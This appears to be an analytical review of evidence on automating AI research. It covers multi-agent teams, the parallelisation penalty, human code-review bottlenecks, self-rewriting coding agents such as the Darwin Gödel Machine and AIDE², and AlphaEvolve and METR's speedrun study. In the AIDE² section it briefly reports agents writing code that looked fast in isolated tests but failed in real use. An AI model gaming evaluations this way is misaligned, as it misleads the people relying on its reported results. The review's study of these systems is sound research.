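On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third examines operations. In the Minecraft tasks, however, each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the wall. The centralised team assigned researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting to separate agents, although only the crafting needed its own agent.

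Kim and colleagues also report that teams rarely help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They call this their most robust finding, but their statistics support it less well than that suggests. The term that tests it in their model, which combines the single agent's score with team size, loses significance once they allow for having only six benchmarks. The single agent's score by itself remains significant, but this shows only that tasks that are easier for one agent are also easier for a team. Better evidence comes from the software repair and command-line benchmarks, where the 45% rule matched the results for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

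Kim and colleagues estimate that independent teams amplify errors 17.2-fold, compared with 7.8-fold for decentralised teams, 5.1-fold for hybrid teams and 4.4-fold for centralised ones. These figures measure the extra work caused by coordination failures, which they infer from records of the agents' runs, rather than the increase in wrong answers. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a failure rate about 1.2 times as high. A manager or a debate between agents does seem to catch mistakes, but teams without either don't let through anywhere near 17 times as many wrong answers.

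They find that the total number of turns grows as team size to the power 1.72, and predict that ten agents would need 157 turns, compared with about 7 for one agent. The exponent is unreliable because the fit doesn't separate the effect of team size from that of team structure. Three agents needed 11 turns when they worked independently and 26 when they debated.

 

Newer experiments mostly confirm that teams of agents do worse than a single agent when the work can't be divided. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested teams on customer service, where the user reveals information turn by turn and the task can't be split up in advance. In the two cases where the single agent was weak enough for the 45% rule to predict a gain from using a team, the team scored 13 and 22 percentage points lower. The team's planner had no access to the tool descriptions, so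 a better design might have narrowed the gap.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with teams of agents on questions that require linking several facts. With equal budgets of reasoning tokens, single agents consistently did as well as teams or better. The paper's explanation is that a message can't contain more information about the problem than its sender had, and usually contains less, while a single agent still has access to all its earlier reasoning.

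### Small teams on long tasks

Wang and colleagues gave agents far more time, 12 hours each, on tasks such as speeding up programs for graphics chips. An automatic scorer graded every attempt. The main model was Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion weights. They compared 100 lone agents with ten teams of ten, whose members shared a forum and had no manager. The best team beat the best lone agent on 10 of 12 tasks, and the teams' scores were 27% higher on average. On a task that involved writing mathematics in a form a computer can check, the best lone agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8.

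The formula for the best of N attempts explains much of this. On a task of classifying the nodes of a network, lone agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 52.1 + 2.5 × 11.8, or 82. Teams averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten should score about 79.0 + 1.5 × 8.5, or 92. Having a tenth as many attempts lowers the teams' expected best score by about 8.5 points, but sharing discoveries raises their average by about 27.

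Wang and colleagues tried a single team of 100 agents on four of their tasks. Ten teams of ten beat it by 8% to 30%, and on all four tasks the single team scored lower with 100 agents than with 64. Adding a manager to the teams of ten also made them worse, although centralised teams had done best on Kim's financial analysis task.

These results conflict less with Kim's than they seem to, because the budgets differ. When agents share 4,800 tokens, every message takes tokens away from reasoning, but agents with 12 hours each run out of ideas before they run out of time. On the network task, a lone agent averaged 52.0 after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12, while two agents working together for 6 hours scored about five points higher. Once one agent has stopped making progress, a developer with spare compute has little reason not to add a second. The evidence for the largest budget is thin, though,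 because Wang and colleagues ran only ten teams of ten per task, so each result for 100 agents in teams comes from a single set of ten teams.

### The parallelisation penalty

Forecasts of AI progress usually represent this crowding and duplication with one number, λ, by assuming that n researchers working at once produce output proportional to n^λ. If λ is 1, there is no penalty, and if λ is 0, extra researchers add nothing.

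| Increase in the number of agents | Output if λ = 0.4 | Output if λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 2.5× | 6.3× |
| 100× | 6.3× | 40× |
| 1,000× | 16× | 251× |

The choice of λ matters a lot at the scale some forecasts consider. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can automate AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. With a thousand times as many, the research output predicted by the two values of λ would differ by a factor of 16.

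Yet nobody has a good measurement of λ. Forecasters often just assume a value such as 0.7. Historical data can't easily settle the value, because progress per researcher can slow either when a field gets crowded or when its remaining problems get harder. Suppose software efficiency A grows at a rate proportional to n^λ × A^(−β), where n is the number of researchers and β measures how quickly problems get harder. If the number of researchers doubles every two years and efficiency doubles every year, steady growth requires λ to be twice β. A λ of 0.4 with a β of 0.2 then fits the record as well as 0.8 with 0.4. The data on research inputs are also poor. The essay *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes using the number of published papers on language processing as a stand-in for the number of researchers.

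The formula may fail for very large n. It implies that, for any λ above zero, enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell gives the counterexample of a robot factory, whose productivity will not double within ten minutes however many engineers join the team. He proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing and recombining their work. That technology can improve, but improving it also takes research.

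Trammell writes that this limit "has barely been studied" and suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time. A few recent experiments come close to this. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) ran four agents in parallel on four tasks. Their average best score was 21% higher than a single agent's on a programming contest problem, but no higher on a task to improve a small language model's training program. A 21% higher score may take far more than 21% more work, so these scores don't measure output. If they did, λ would be 0.14 on the first task and zero on the second.

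On the same kind of training task, *AutoScientists* (2026) credits its improvements to three teams of agents that worked separately on the model's architecture, training schedule and learning rule. The division of work may therefore matter as much as the number of agents. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits a smooth curve to the performance of research agents and finds diminishing returns from adding agents and from running them longer. But its formula assumes that unlimited agents would eventually reach a perfect score, so the good fit is not evidence against a ceiling like Trammell's.

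### What still waits for people

In most real projects, people still do some of the steps. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats their share of the work as the serial fraction in Amdahl's law. If human judgement takes up 10% of a project, no number of agents can make it more than ten times as fast.

Software companies provide the best data on this question. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output within a year. The measure was pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review. By April 2026, the monthly average per active developer had risen 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3. The paper's main estimate of AI's contribution is 1.46-fold, based on comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues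 in the same months. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending per developer on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose about 20-fold while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

Code review did not keep up with code writing. The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold but its number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. AI review increased instead, from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

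The company partly removed its bottleneck by asking less of people. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, this measure would miss code that works today but is hard to maintain, and He and colleagues had no data on defects or outages.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work through to finished products. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

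| Measure | Output after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for the people who have to test, combine and release it. If code and human effort have equal weight and human effort stays fixed, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

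The study also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. The new apps may be worse, or people may need time to discover them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study covers agents that still depended on people at most stages, so its estimates are little help in predicting what would happen if AI also took over reviewing and releasing.

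### Has AI repealed Brooks's law?

In *The 50-year-old law that governed every software company just broke* (2026), Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, argue that AI makes Brooks's law more or less irrelevant. They say traditional software needs large teams that must coordinate, while a small team can build a better AI model by using more data and computing power. Companies can therefore turn money into results without hiring many more engineers. According to their internal data, larger AI companies earn nearly three times as much revenue per employee as other software and technology companies.

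Casado and Nagaraj are right that it is easier to buy chips than a well-coordinated workforce, and higher spending has driven most of the growth in training compute. But a company that keeps its team small doesn't disprove Brooks's law, because ten people have only 45 communication channels between them. Casado and Nagaraj also offer no evidence about large numbers of agents working together, and in Wang's experiments a team of 100 agents did worse than a team of 64.

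## What happens when an AI agent rewrites its own code?

Running more copies of an agent doesn't change the agent. But an agent that writes software can also edit its own scaffold. Most systems that do this follow the same loop:

1. The agent reads the source code of its scaffold, usually along with records of tasks it has failed.
2. It writes a change, which produces a new version of the agent.
3. The new version attempts a set of test tasks.
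4. Depending on the results, the system adopts the new version, stores it for later or discards it.

The next round starts from one of the surviving versions. In most of these systems, the language model's weights stay fixed. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) represent an agent as A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold, the only part that changes between rounds.

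Some agents described as self-improving don't change themselves. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026), an agent spends 15 sessions improving a separate program, such as one that packs circles into a square. The program gets better, but the agent's scaffold and model stay the same.

### From proofs to experiments

The original Gödel machine, a theoretical design described in *Goedel Machines*, would change its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement, whereas practical systems test their changes instead.

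An early example is STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2024. It starts with a short "improver" program that prompts a language model for better versions of another program and keeps the best one. STOP then runs the improver on the improver's own code and scores each new version by how well it improves other programs. The language model generated known search methods this way, including genetic algorithms.

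The Gödel Agent and SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, followed in 2025. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA as the first coding agent to edit its entire codebase. After each round of tests, the best version so far makes the next change. One part of it studies the earlier results and proposes an improvement, another writes the code, and a separate step checks it. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-agent changes its scaffold while working on a task, mostly by making new tools.

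### The Darwin and Huxley Gödel Machines

A system that always builds on its best version can get stuck, because a change that lowers the score may make a larger improvement possible later. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), introduced in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), therefore keeps an archive of agents. The archive began with a single agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, DGM picks parents from the archive, guided by their test scores, and each parent writes a modified copy of itself. Copies that work join the archive and can become parents.

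One of DGM's benchmarks was Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages. New agents first attempted 10 exercises, which exposed the worst failures, and promising agents went on to 50. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, the score on the full set rose from 14.2% to 30.7% after 80 versions. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) puts the cost of a DGM search at more than $22,000 on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which an agent has to repair real faults in open-source software.

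The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), also from 2025, instead chooses parents by the combined results of each agent's clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 30 of 50 tests, and its three children pass 20 of 50 each. Agent B passes only 26, but its three children pass 32 each. A scores higher on its own, but B's clade has passed 122 of 200 tests and A's only 90, so HGM favours B.

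HGM doesn't always pick the clade with the best record, because a new clade may have had only a few tests. For each agent, it draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(κ(1 + s), κ(1 + f))

where s and f are the passes and failures in the agent's clade, and κ controls how closely the draws follow the record. The agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. A clade with few tests has widely spread draws, so it sometimes wins.

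HGM creates a new agent when N^α is at least the number of agents in the archive, where N is the number of tests run so far and α is between 0 and 1. Otherwise, it tests an existing agent further. If α is 0.5, for example, 100 tests allow about 10 agents and 400 tests allow about 20, so the average number of tests per agent rises from 10 to 20.

Using Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, the starting agent scored 20.0% on Polyglot. DGM raised this to 27.1% and HGM to 30.5%. HGM used 347 hours of processor time, while DGM used more than 2,000.

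### More evidence for each change

DGM and HGM show the agent one failed attempt at a time, so it can't easily tell a general weakness from a quirk of the task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) adds two kinds of edit to HGM's search. In one, the agent compares its own attempts at two tasks. In the other, it compares its failed attempt with an attempt at the same task by an agent from another branch of the archive.

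A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why this might help. Suppose a task depends on five parts of the scaffold and the agent fails because one of them is faulty. A random guess finds the fault one time in five. If the same fault also causes a second task to fail, and that task uses only two of the five parts, a guess between those two is right half the time. Comparing the two failures requires no extra tests because the archive already contains both attempts.

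Liu and colleagues tested their method, the Mendel Gödel Machine, against HGM. Both began with the same agent, used the same model (Qwen3.6-35B) and were limited to 200 tests and 24 new versions. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark with checked tasks, the starting agent scored 68.3%. HGM raised that to 73.3%, and the Mendel Gödel Machine raised it to 78.3%. On Polyglot, the starting agent scored 50.8%, compared with 77.9% after HGM and 93.2% after the Mendel Gödel Machine.

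The five-point difference on SWE-bench is only three tasks, which is one reason for caution. Another is that without the edits that compare branches, the Mendel version scored 74.6% on Polyglot, lower than HGM, which has neither of the new kinds of edit. Either comparing an agent's own attempts lowers scores when used alone, or scores vary by several points from run to run. The complete method's 15-point lead on Polyglot is harder to explain by chance.

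### Cutting the cost of testing

Testing is the most expensive part of the loop. In one of Fu's set-ups, writing a new version cost 12 cents and testing it on 50 Polyglot tasks cost $6. Their method, SIFT, asks a language model to compare the code of each new agent with that of up to ten strong earlier ones, at about 4 cents per comparison. It converts the wins and losses into a strength θ for each agent, using the Bradley–Terry model:

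probability that i beats j = θ_i / (θ_i + θ_j)

An agent with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 three times out of four. SIFT can choose new parents from these rankings before the slower tests finish, and it tests the most promising agents first. When the judge read the complete code, the rankings were fairly informative, with a correlation of 0.68 between an agent's rank and its Polyglot score. The correlation fell to 0.40 when the judge read only the changes.

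With Qwen3-Coder-30B, SIFT reached 31.1% on Polyglot for $34 and 224 hours of processor time, about the same score as HGM with a third less processor time. With o3-mini, it reached 35.1%, and three repeat runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%, compared with 30.7% for DGM. The best judge, GPT-5.4, is much stronger than o3-mini, so the agent gained partly from a better model's advice. SIFT scored 31.6% with the weaker GPT-5-mini as judge and 29.8% without a judge.

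Ren and colleagues go further with ELITE, which never tests new agents on tasks during the search. In each round, the model identifies seven weaknesses in the current scaffold and writes a separate new version to fix each one. Automatic checks remove versions that don't run. The model then reads the rest, decides which changes complement, duplicate or conflict with each other, and combines the compatible ones into one new version. In one round, it combined a change that let the agent read a command's full output with one that let it see whether the command had failed. If the combined version fails a stricter set of checks, ELITE keeps the old version.

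They tested the three methods with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with some faults of its own, and averaged the results over three runs.

| Method | Score before | Score after | Tests during the search | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | 60.0% | 86.7% | 810 | 43.2 | $45 |
| HGM | 60.0% | 88.3% | 800 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 60.0% | 85.6% | 0 | 4.9 | $8 |

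The final scores are within two tasks of each other, but DGM and HGM used these same 60 tasks to guide their searches, while ELITE did not. The cost of a DGM search has fallen from more than $22,000 to $45, although the two searches used different models and benchmarks.

ELITE probably succeeded in large part because its starting agent was poor. After the search ended, Ren and colleagues tested the seven separate versions from the first successful round. Six of them scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, so almost any sensible change produced most of the total gain. The seventh scored 3.3%, so the checks alone can't guarantee a good agent. The checks are still essential, because without them ELITE finished at 59.4%, slightly below where it started.

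### Do the gains carry over to other tasks?

Ren et al. and Liu et al. both took agents developed on one benchmark and tested them on others without further changes. The table shows the change from the starting agent in percentage points. The first three rows are from Ren et al.'s experiments with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the last two are from Liu et al.'s with Qwen3.6-35B.

| Method | Benchmark used for development | Other benchmarks |
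|---|---|---|
| DGM | SWE-bench Pro: +26.7 | Verified: −0.7; Polyglot: −1.3 |
| HGM | SWE-bench Pro: +28.3 | Verified: +1.3; Polyglot: +0.7 |
| ELITE | SWE-bench Pro: +25.6 | Verified: +9.3; Polyglot: +5.3 |
| HGM | Polyglot: +27.1 | Pro: −3.4; Multilingual: +1.6 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot: +42.4 | Pro: +10.0; Multilingual: +13.3 |

The gains from DGM and HGM almost disappeared on other benchmarks, even though those also tested programming. ELITE and the Mendel version kept between 21% and 36% of theirs. Ren and colleagues also tried a version of ELITE that tested the seven candidates and kept the best. It scored 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, higher than any of the three methods, but 62.0% on Polyglot, below the starting agent's 64.0%. Repeated selection on one set of tasks seems to produce agents that suit those tasks.

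The gains carry over better to other models. Liu and colleagues developed scaffolds with Qwen3.6-35B and then ran them with the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. HGM's scaffold raised that model's score from 45% to 70%, and Mendel's raised it to 75%. Fu and colleagues also found that SIFT's scaffolds helped two newer OpenAI models. However, Liu's test used the same 60 tasks that had guided the search, so a scaffold adapted to those tasks would still have an advantage with the new model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also started far below the smaller Qwen model's 68.3%, which suggests that the starting scaffold suited it badly.

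### Rewriting a research agent

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the loop to an agent that does AI research. Their system, AIDE², has two levels. The inner agent gets a program and tries to raise its score within a fixed dollar budget, so it can't do better simply by spending more. The outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code and keeps a rewrite if the new inner agent does better across a range of tasks. The inner agent can see one set of scores, but the outer agent chooses rewrites using scores from separate data that the inner agent never sees.

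In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the average grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues then used four benchmarks not used in the search to compare the agents with AIDE_human, a research agent that engineers at Weco AI had developed over two years.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | After 47 steps | After 85 steps | AIDE_human |
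|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine learning research) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

This is the best evidence so far that a rewritten scaffold can help on unfamiliar tasks. The weather result is striking because no task used for selection involved weather or physics, but it comes from one task with three attempts per agent. On a separate set of tasks, the rewritten agent was also less likely (32%, down from 55%) to write code that looked fast in an isolated test but crashed or lost most of its speed-up in real use.

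The rewritten agent's advantage over human engineering is smaller than it looks. AIDE_human did slightly worse than the simple starting agent on ALE-Bench, so beating it there is weak evidence of outdoing two years of engineering. On FML-Bench, where AIDE_human outscored six other research agents, the rewritten agent's lead is far smaller than the margin of error. It is still impressive that eight days of automated search matched an established product on that benchmark.

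Ouroboros is an agent that rewrites itself during ordinary use. One copy, called Hope, ran for 161 days and used $110,600 worth of model time. People told it about faults, such as sending the same message twice, and it decided which to fix. Other AI models reviewed its changes before they took effect. In *Ouroboros*, Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) compared a frozen version of the system with human-engineered agents running the same models. On 655 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the frozen version solved 58.2% and OpenAI's Codex solved 59.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. On GAIA, a test of research and tool use, it scored 78.2% and Anthropic's Claude Code scored 78.8%. It beat Claude Code by 0.230 to 0.186 on CL-Bench, which measures learning over a series of tasks.

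Self-written scaffolds can therefore compete with good human-engineered ones, but they haven't shown a consistent advantage when both use the same model.

### A better agent or a better improver?

An agent can become better at repairing software without becoming better at redesigning itself. DGM is based on the assumption that the two skills go together because changing the agent's code is a programming task, but the agent also has to work out what to change. Liu and colleagues warn that a model specialised in coding but weaker at general reasoning may be worse at improving itself.

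HGM comes closer to measuring the ability to improve, because it is based on how an agent's descendants perform. But descendants can do well because they inherited good code, even if the agent that modified it was no better than average. To separate the improver's skill from the quality of the inherited code, researchers have to give different improvers the same agent to modify.

During the eight-day run, AIDE_human wrote every rewrite using Claude Opus 4.7, while the inner agents used the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. The improved agents never took over the job of improving, so the run was not recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. Srikanth and colleagues then gave that job to the inner agent from step 47, in what they call an ignition test. They had both AIDE_human and the step-47 agent try to improve the step-47 agent, in three runs of 50 steps each.

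The runs led by AIDE_human reached an average grade of 0.782, and those led by the step-47 agent reached 0.780. The step-47 agent got close to its final level in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for AIDE_human, but individual runs varied too much to show that it was faster. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. An agent produced by the loop can keep the loop going, but these runs don't show that it does so better than the agent that produced it.

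DGM can't modify how it maintains the archive or selects parents, but some systems let the agent change the improvement procedure too. Hyperagents, a 2026 system, combines the agent and the procedure that edits it in one program, so it can rewrite both. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) attributes gains across several domains to this approach, but better scores alone don't show that the procedure got better at finding improvements.

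Changing the procedure can also backfire. Liang and colleagues gave agents short statements of values to guide what they changed next. Agents told to prefer bold changes did better than agents with no stated values, while those told to be cautious did worse. When the agents could revise these statements, the best-performing values became less effective and the worst became more effective.

### Why a fixed model limits the gains

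A scaffold controls what the model sees, which tools it has, how many attempts it makes and which answer it keeps. It can't use an idea that the model never produces. Suppose a model could solve 90% of a set of tasks with a perfect scaffold, but its current scaffold causes it to fail a third of those, so it scores 60%. Better scaffolds can raise the score by half, to 90%, but no further. More attempts per task might raise that limit, but they take more compute and each adds less than the one before.

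Some of the improvements are clearly one-off, such as a cut in prompt length too large for any later rewrite to repeat. The starting agent in AIDE² put its whole history into many of its prompts, so they kept getting longer. The rewritten agent used short summaries instead, which made prompts about 50 times shorter by the end of a run on two of the benchmarks and left money for more attempts.

The results also show signs of levelling off. In one ELITE run, the first successful round raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the next four together added only 5 points. Percentage-point gains shrink as scores approach 100%, but growth in the odds of success also slowed. The first round tripled the odds, and the next four together multiplied them by about 1.5. In AIDE², the agents from steps 47 and 85 performed about equally on three of the four new benchmarks. The ignition test restarted from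 step 47 with two different improvers, and both finished at nearly the same grade as the original run.

ELITE did keep improving when Ren and colleagues started it from mini-swe-agent, an established human-engineered scaffold, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model. Its SWE-bench Pro score rose from 71.7% to 73.3% after the first accepted version, 80.0% after the third and 83.3% after the sixth. This is only one run, but it shows that the largest gain doesn't always come first.

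A better model can easily raise an agent's score more than all this work on the scaffold. The best agent that Fu and colleagues built around Qwen3-Coder-30B scored 32.0% on Polyglot. Qwen3.6-35B, a newer model of similar size, scored 50.8% in Liu's experiments before any rewriting. Fu's score covers all 225 exercises and Liu's only 60, and the starting scaffolds may also have differed, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

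But a good scaffold can sometimes make up for a weaker model. On ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash with the final AIDE² scaffold scored 1,858, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 with the starting scaffold scored 1,796. On MLE-Bench, the final scaffold made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

To get past the limit of a fixed model, an agent would have to change the weights too. Srikanth and colleagues cite two methods from 2026 that come closer to this. WHALE adjusts a model's weights and scaffold together, and the other method adjusts weights and prompts. In both, a separate procedure adjusts the agent, so the agent isn't retraining itself. Adding training would also make the loop slower and more expensive. ELITE can finish ten rounds in about five hours because it only has to edit and check a program.

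## How much do AI systems speed up the making of their successors?

An agent can also modify itself indirectly, by improving the code, chips or methods that people will use to train the next model. Only the successor benefits, and it may then find further improvements. The important measure is how much sooner the successor arrives, or how much better it is.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the first well-documented case, a coding agent of the same name that runs on Google's Gemini models. It searches for better programs in a loop:

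1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it, and an evaluator, which is another program that scores any solution.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
3. Two language models write changes to these programs. Gemini Flash is fast and explores many ideas, while the more powerful Gemini Pro makes fewer but deeper suggestions.
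4. The evaluator runs and scores each new program.
5. The best programs go into the database, and the next round draws on them.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares AlphaEvolve's search to natural selection, with the language models supplying the mutations. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve needs varied programs as well as high-scoring ones. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two techniques that help maintain this variety. Island models keep several populations of programs apart, and MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

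AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini's code. The kernel that performs it became 23% faster, but Gemini's training time fell by only 1%. A kernel that works 1.23 times as fast takes 19% less time, so this one must have accounted for about 5% of the training time. Amdahl's law implies that even reducing the kernel's running time to zero would have saved only that 5%.

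At the assumed rate of threefold a year, software improves by 1% about every three days. Training is also only one stage in making a model, so cutting training time by 1% shortens the time needed to make the successor by less than 1%.

Google DeepMind also reports that a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve discovered recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity, and that a simplified arithmetic circuit went into the design of a coming generation of TPUs, Google's AI chips. It says optimising a kernel took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. The time saved may matter more than the 1%, because engineers can spend it on other parts of the system.

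But people still have to tell AlphaEvolve what counts as a good solution. Google DeepMind says it set up most of its experiments on more than 50 open mathematical problems in a matter of hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), however, reports that experts using the system for mathematical work spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions.

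### From kernels to training recipes

*AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design TPUs. In two days, the tool had also found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The announcement gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, but it reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google's engineers had probably already found most of the easy savings in Gemini, which would explain why the tool achieved so much more at Klarna.

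Other developers have built similar systems. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes Meta's system, which made one group of operations 1.5 to 2 times as fast on production workloads and cut development time from weeks to hours. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, so the method doesn't depend on Google's own models.

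Two systems from early 2026 worked on the same kernel from AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein shapes. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that in January, TTT-Discover, which keeps training its model while it works on a problem, beat the best human version by more than 15%. In February, *Aster* (2026) reported a time of 1,114 microseconds, 4% less than TTT-Discover's 1,161.

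Agents have also started to improve whole training programs. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, which lets an agent edit the training code of a small language model and test each change in about five minutes. Cunningham and Shetty report that it tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that worked together. Those changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy called them real but not groundbreaking, and many only adjusted settings.

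### The NanoGPT speedrun

These successes don't show how agents compare with people, because developers seldom publish their failures or what a search cost. A public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, allows a comparison. Contestants try to train a language model with 124 million weights to a fixed level of error as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the time from 45 minutes to under 2, a 33-fold speed-up. People did nearly all of this work. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, analysed the first 77 records and found four that credited an AI agent alongside a person.

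To compare agents with people, METR (2026) first estimated how much human work an improvement takes. Two of the most productive contributors said six of their records had taken 142 hours in total for a combined 9.8% improvement, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also asked a language model to estimate the hours behind every record. The model's estimates for those six were too low, so METR multiplied all its estimates by 1.58. METR settled on about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

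METR calls this figure highly uncertain. The figure leaves out the time contributors spent on general thinking and discussing ideas with each other, as well as the work of outside researchers whose ideas they borrowed. The effort needed for each 1% improvement stayed surprisingly steady as training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, although METR doubts this would hold over a wider range.

METR then gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 to cover its running costs and the chips for its experiments. Each model worked alone for up to five days, starting from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. METR retested the results because random variation in training times can look like progress.

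GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did not make training any faster. GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human labour would have made it about 4% faster.

The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of the two best models' ideas were good enough to merge into the official code, though these accounted for only 50% to 60% of the speed-up. He called one of GPT-5.5's changes, a faster way of loading data, the "coolest one". He described most of the others as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less likely to help with other models.

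METR summarises each model's performance as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent is cheaper, and above it the person is. The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
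| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. In most runs, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the agents' costs, while the human estimate covers only labour. The contributors say they each spent just a few thousand dollars on computing, so including it wouldn't raise the human figure much. METR's set-up also gave the agents constant access to 32 chips, which encouraged wasteful experiments. METR thinks a cheaper set-up would hardly change the horizons, because the agents made most of their progress early and extra spending added little.

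METR's test also left out the newest models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. And the test didn't include people working with agents, which is how most AI research now happens.

### Picking the low apples

Running an agent ten times might not beat $10,000 of human work, even if the agent can beat a person on a $1,000 budget. Cunningham and Shetty of METR explain this by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. An agent picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches, while a person picks slowly but can reach every apple.

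Let h be the share of apples within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A the rates at which they find apples. Then:

apples remaining = h e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − h) e^(−r_H x_H)

The first term covers the low apples, which both agents and people can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick. Suppose agents can reach 20% of the apples and find them ten times as fast as people for the same money (r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1). The table shows the share of all apples picked when the whole budget goes to agents or to people.

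| Budget | People only | Agents only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 12.6% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 17.3% |
| 5 | 39.3% | 19.9% |
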